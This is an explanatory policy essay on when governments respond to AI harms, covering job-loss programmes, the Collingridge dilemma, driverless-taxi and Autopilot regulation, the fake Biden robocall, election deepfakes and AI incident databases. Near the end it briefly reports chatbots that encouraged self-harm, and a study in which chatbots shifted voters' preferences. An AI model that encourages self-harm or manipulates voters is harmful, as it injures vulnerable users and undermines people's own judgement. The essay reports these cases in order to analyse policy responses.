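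Waiting has the lower expected cost if *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the probability of large job losses, *L* is the extra harm caused by the delay, and *C* is the cost of the programme. For a $30 billion programme and a *p* of 50%, waiting is better if the delay adds less than $30 billion of harm. If *p* is 80%, the limit falls to $7.5 billion.

The case for waiting depends on the harm being slow or reversible, but job loss is often sudden and irreversible. Louis Jacobson and colleagues studied Pennsylvania in the 1980s and found that experienced workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms suffered long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. Young people who can't get a first job may also miss the training they would need for the next one.

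Waiting also makes sense only if the government learns something from it. If the statistics in three years are as ambiguous as today's, the government will have learned little and lost time it could have used to prepare.

A cheap first step may be better than either choice. Suppose the government spends $3 billion now on better data and a payment system that it can switch on quickly, and this cuts the extra harm from a fast shock from $40 billion to $10 billion. The average cost falls to $33 billion, compared with $40 billion for acting now and $45 billion for waiting unprepared. American unemployment insurance already does something similar by allowing benefits to last longer in states where unemployment passes a set level.

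### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

The problem of when to control a new technology is much older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the harm, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

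The dilemma applies to both the technology that replaces workers and the policies meant to help them. A government that discourages companies from replacing junior staff today might protect the wrong occupations. In ten years it may know which ones needed help, but by then companies could have reorganised to work without beginners. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later, which is a reason to prefer temporary payments to, say, a permanent tax on robots.

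The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired for a group of governments, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly, so policymakers may have to decide how to respond to a risk before there is much scientific evidence about it. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for firmer evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready.

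The two dilemmas need different remedies. In Collingridge's dilemma, control gets harder with time, so it helps to keep options open. The evidence dilemma is partly a shortage of information, which governments can reduce by funding research or requiring companies to report what they know. This shortage should be fairly easy to reduce for jobs, because employers know whom they hire and dismiss, even if they can't always say why.

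### What governments have enacted

Some existing measures would help workers displaced by AI, though governments designed most of them for other purposes.

- In the United States, a 1988 law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. A separate federal programme retrained and supported workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, but it stopped taking new petitions in July 2022.
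- In 2025, Congress extended federal student grants to job training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. These grants are for students on low incomes and don't depend on having lost a job.
- Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file layoff notices whether automation contributed.
- The European Union's fund for displaced workers has covered job losses from automation since 2021. It normally helps only when at least 200 workers lose their jobs.
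- Since April 2025, Singapore has paid people who lose their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work.

New York's question comes closest to a measure aimed at AI, but it gives workers no direct help. Employers also have little reason to answer yes, since a company that blames AI for layoffs risks bad publicity.

Other ideas are still proposals. In November 2025, US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Mills describes a Newsweek event, held a week after the midterms, where speakers discussed job training, rules for AI-related layoffs and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, doubted that such payments would be large enough. Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic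 campaigns, said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet".

Mamo also pointed out that it can be hard to tell when automation caused a job loss. That is a serious problem for a programme that pays only people who lost their jobs to AI. The old trade programme had a similar problem, because workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this by paying people whatever the cause. Improving that insurance would be useful even if the forecasts of mass unemployment are wrong again.

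## Driverless taxis, driver assistance and election deepfakes: quick responses, slow ones and false alarms

People have predicted other AI dangers too early, besides mass unemployment, and have responded to some others within days. A supposed cause of neglect probably doesn't explain slow responses if it is just as common where people responded quickly.

Driverless taxis and cars with driver assistance use similar technology on the same streets, but American regulators treated them very differently.

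| What happened | First official restriction | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, March 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's testing | 8 days |
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits | 22 days |
| Waymo taxis enter roadworks, November 2026 | California bars them from freeways | 6 days |
| Fake Biden phone calls, January 2024 | Regulator rules on AI voices | 18 days |
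| Investigators recommend limits on Tesla's Autopilot, September 2017 | Recall | 6 years 3 months |

The first four rows measure time from an incident, not from the first public warning, so those times are shorter than the full response lag.

### Permits that regulators can withdraw

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber stopped testing on public roads almost at once and did not resume for nine months. A week after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

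The response was quick, but it came after a missed warning. Five days before the crash, an Uber manager had emailed executives that the cars were routinely in accidents. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but that Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors closed the taxi business in December 2024.

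In November 2026, before anyone got hurt, the DMV barred driverless cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, from California's freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states too. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV acted because the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

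The ban could be an overreaction. Waymo calculates that across 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Passengers who now take the freeway with a human driver may be less safe. But Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of those miles probably come from city streets and are weak evidence about safety in freeway roadworks. The ban is also narrow, which limits the harm if the DMV is wrong. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

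Regulators could move this fast because a driverless taxi company needs their permission to operate, and they can withdraw it without first proving exactly what went wrong. The company then loses money every day until it can show that it has fixed the problem.

### Driver assistance and the blamed driver

Tesla needed no such permission to sell Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. American carmakers certify their own cars. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, can force a recall only if it establishes that a car has a safety defect or breaks a standard.

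In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, on Autopilot, drove into a truck crossing the highway. NHTSA opened an inquiry within two months and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that Brown should have had at least seven seconds to see the truck.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes, studied the same crash and agreed that Brown had relied too much on Autopilot, but added that Autopilot's design had let him. In September 2017, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were built for and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. General Motors showed that both were feasible that autumn, when it launched a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to track the driver's gaze. By 2020, the other five carmakers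 had replied to the board, but Tesla hadn't.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry in August 2021, after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and added more warnings to their software. A few months later, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It then opened another inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

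Blaming the driver slowed the response because it made each crash look already explained. If an inattentive driver had caused the crash, the car seemed to have no defect, and a regulator could close the case. The design problem was visible only to someone who compared crashes. One driver who hits a parked fire engine may be careless, but when several do, it suggests that the system encourages people to stop watching. After hundreds of uneventful trips, a driver learns to trust the system, just as users of other AI tools do.

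The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control. As long as blamed drivers and their insurers pay for crashes, the carmaker has less reason to change the design.

Sometimes the driver is at fault. A Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family sued both Tesla and the driver, who said the car had been on Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

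In the Uber case, too, most of the blame fell on a person, the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. But the cars had stopped operating years before her plea. Blaming a person therefore seems to delay action mainly when a regulator has to settle the cause before it can act.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone and killed a 22-year-old woman at the roadside. It found Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce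 it. They argue that such large awards discourage useful innovation.

Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one over a pedestrian's death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*) and one over a fatal collision with a fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The judge in the fire truck case had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to IT之家 (2026, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*). A settlement compensates the family without a verdict on whether the design was at fault.

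Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals, so the argument over its safety no longer involves a driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the regulator opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began. The next month, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as supporting evidence and no crashes. Both actions began quickly, as did the 2016 inquiry into Autopilot, but neither the audit nor the review has restricted anything yet.

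### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls and later said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI.

On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally bans calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent.

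The FCC could act this quickly because an old law described the method of calling and didn't depend on a particular technology. The agency only had to decide that a cloned voice is artificial, which is hard to dispute, so it didn't need a vote in Congress or a new set of duties. It had also done some of the work before the scandal, having asked for public comments on AI calls the previous November. In Kingdon's terms, the problem arose when a solution was ready, and no powerful industry wanted to defend calls that faked the president's voice.

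The ruling probably changed less than the headlines suggested. The fake Biden message was a recording, so the 1991 law arguably covered it already. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, against falsifying caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. That month, the Supreme Court decided that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law.

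The FCC was much less successful when it needed a new rule. In July 2024, it proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI use in political advertisements, but the proposal stalled.

### The election deepfakes that mostly didn't come

The Biden call looked like the start of a much bigger problem. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That September, the Pew Research Center found that 57% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread false information about the election. Texas had passed a law against election deepfakes as early as 2019, and about 20 states had such laws by the 2024 vote.

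Most counts found far fewer fakes than people had feared.

- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024.
- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral AI fakes during the UK's general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.
- The News Literacy Project, an American education group, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation on the US election and found AI in about 6% of them.
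- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world. Half weren't meant to deceive anyone.

Four groups using different methods all found that AI played a small role, which is good evidence that the predicted wave of election deepfakes didn't happen. Each count has gaps, though. Meta was judging its own platforms, and fact-checkers don't see private messages. Counting fakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

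Kapoor and Narayanan argue convincingly that the forecasts about election deepfakes were wrong because they assumed the cost of making a good fake was holding liars back. An old video with a false caption costs almost nothing, and it may be enough to convince people who already dislike the politician.

Precautions may have helped somewhat. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the election. Many of those requests were probably jokes, and a determined propagandist could have used freely available software, so the precautions seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between the forecasts and the result.

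Election deepfakes could still become more dangerous. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a faked news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. The same month, the Republican Party's Senate campaign group released an AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a quote he had given only to a news outlet.

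Persuasive chatbots may matter more than fake videos. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In Canada and Poland, the chatbot shifted opposing voters' support by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect, but most voters won't spend several minutes debating a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

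The false alarm also caused problems. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes for violating free speech. Lawmakers spent years on rare election deepfakes and left the far more common sexual ones for later.

### Cars, deepfakes and the news

A few famous cases can support almost any theory, so measuring whole categories of harm would help. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles and 296 with deepfakes, all from the AI Incident Database, with the methods health agencies use to track epidemics.

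They first corrected for the delay between an incident and the reports about it. They then tried to adjust for how much people use the technology, since twice as many crashes may only mean twice as many cars. For vehicles, they used data on miles driven in California, which were available for only four years. For deepfakes, they also adjusted for the number of Google searches for the word. Finally, they used a statistical method to look for dates when the level of risk seemed to change.

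Vehicle incidents rose after well-known accidents in 2016, 2018 and 2023 and then subsided, usually within a year. Deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months of data. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the technology. A few companies run driverless fleets under permits, so "when a regulator called, someone answered". Deepfake software, by contrast, is in the hands of thousands of anonymous people.

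That explanation is plausible, but the deepfake measurements only weakly support it. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers added up the stars, which are roughly bookmarks, for eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every two years. This method misses people who make deepfakes on commercial websites, and it counts programmers who starred a project but never ran it.

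The study links the March 2022 rise to the release of two programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both were first released on GitHub in 2023, more than a year after the rise began, so they can't have caused it.

The date is also uncertain. In the study's own checks, the main rise begins in September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023, depending on the settings. The 43 months are also an average, and another method placed 13 of them in a low-risk group. With finer divisions, risk returns almost to its long-run average in 2025 because the number of stars had grown so much, even though recorded incidents had reached 13.2 a month. The safest conclusion is that news reports of deepfake harm rose from less than one a month before 2022 to an average of 6.5 a month afterwards, and have continued.

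The researchers also credit a TikTok policy from August 2020 with a large fall in risk. But they compared the three months before the policy with the three months after, and the database contained only about one deepfake incident per quarter at the time, so one or two incidents could have produced the result.

### News reports and mandatory records

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check news-based data against official reports, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the news-based database and then from the official reports.

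The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, but there are only 74, so the exact kappa may be wrong. Still, the two records clearly had very little in common.

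After Cruise's suspension, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none because its cars were off the road. Yet the news-based measure of risk rose because journalists were writing about Cruise. The apparent rise and fall of driverless incidents may therefore partly reflect changes in news coverage. None of the 17 accidents, rules and company decisions that the study examined had a statistically significant effect on the vehicle data.

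This is only partly a fault in the database. Official records include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, so news reports could still be a decent guide to unusual or serious accidents. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the numbers because a formula alone isn't enough.

Most other AI harms have no official record to compare. As of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents as such, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and only to extreme events.

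Without such records, it is difficult even to count incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described problems affecting many people, so the researchers estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

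Mandatory reports are also less useful if outsiders can't read them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in these records, but the public versions are redacted. A report that the system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and the redactions often remove the details a reader would need to judge whether it did.

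### Who gets an answer

A regulator may know which company to contact and still get little from it, as the Autopilot case suggests. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers 962 incidents from the same database. Incidents in which one known organisation had both built and operated the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a recorded response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or operated the system made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response.

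The recorded responses are poor evidence that anonymous offenders are more accountable than companies. Only 48 incidents had any recorded response, and the database's editors began labelling responses in 2023, long after many of the Tesla crashes. They also used the label loosely, and only five of the 163 labelled reports were official statements that a responsible company had volunteered. In the anonymous cases, which mostly involved deepfakes, the "responses" came from victims, parents and lawmakers demanding action.

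Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies give fuller answers to organisations they harm than to individuals. Their main example is Microsoft, which published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016. When it harmed The Guardian in 2023 by placing an AI-generated poll about a woman's death beside the newspaper's article, it opened an investigation within a month. The idea is plausible, since a newspaper has lawyers and readers, but two incidents seven years apart can't establish it. Microsoft may simply have faced higher expectations by 2023.

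The evidence that existing law makes a difference is slightly better. The database had recorded responses to seven incidents in which a system built and run by a single organisation harmed its users. In three, authorities held the company to account, sometimes under older trade or data laws. In the other four, the companies mostly issued statements or temporarily switched off a feature.
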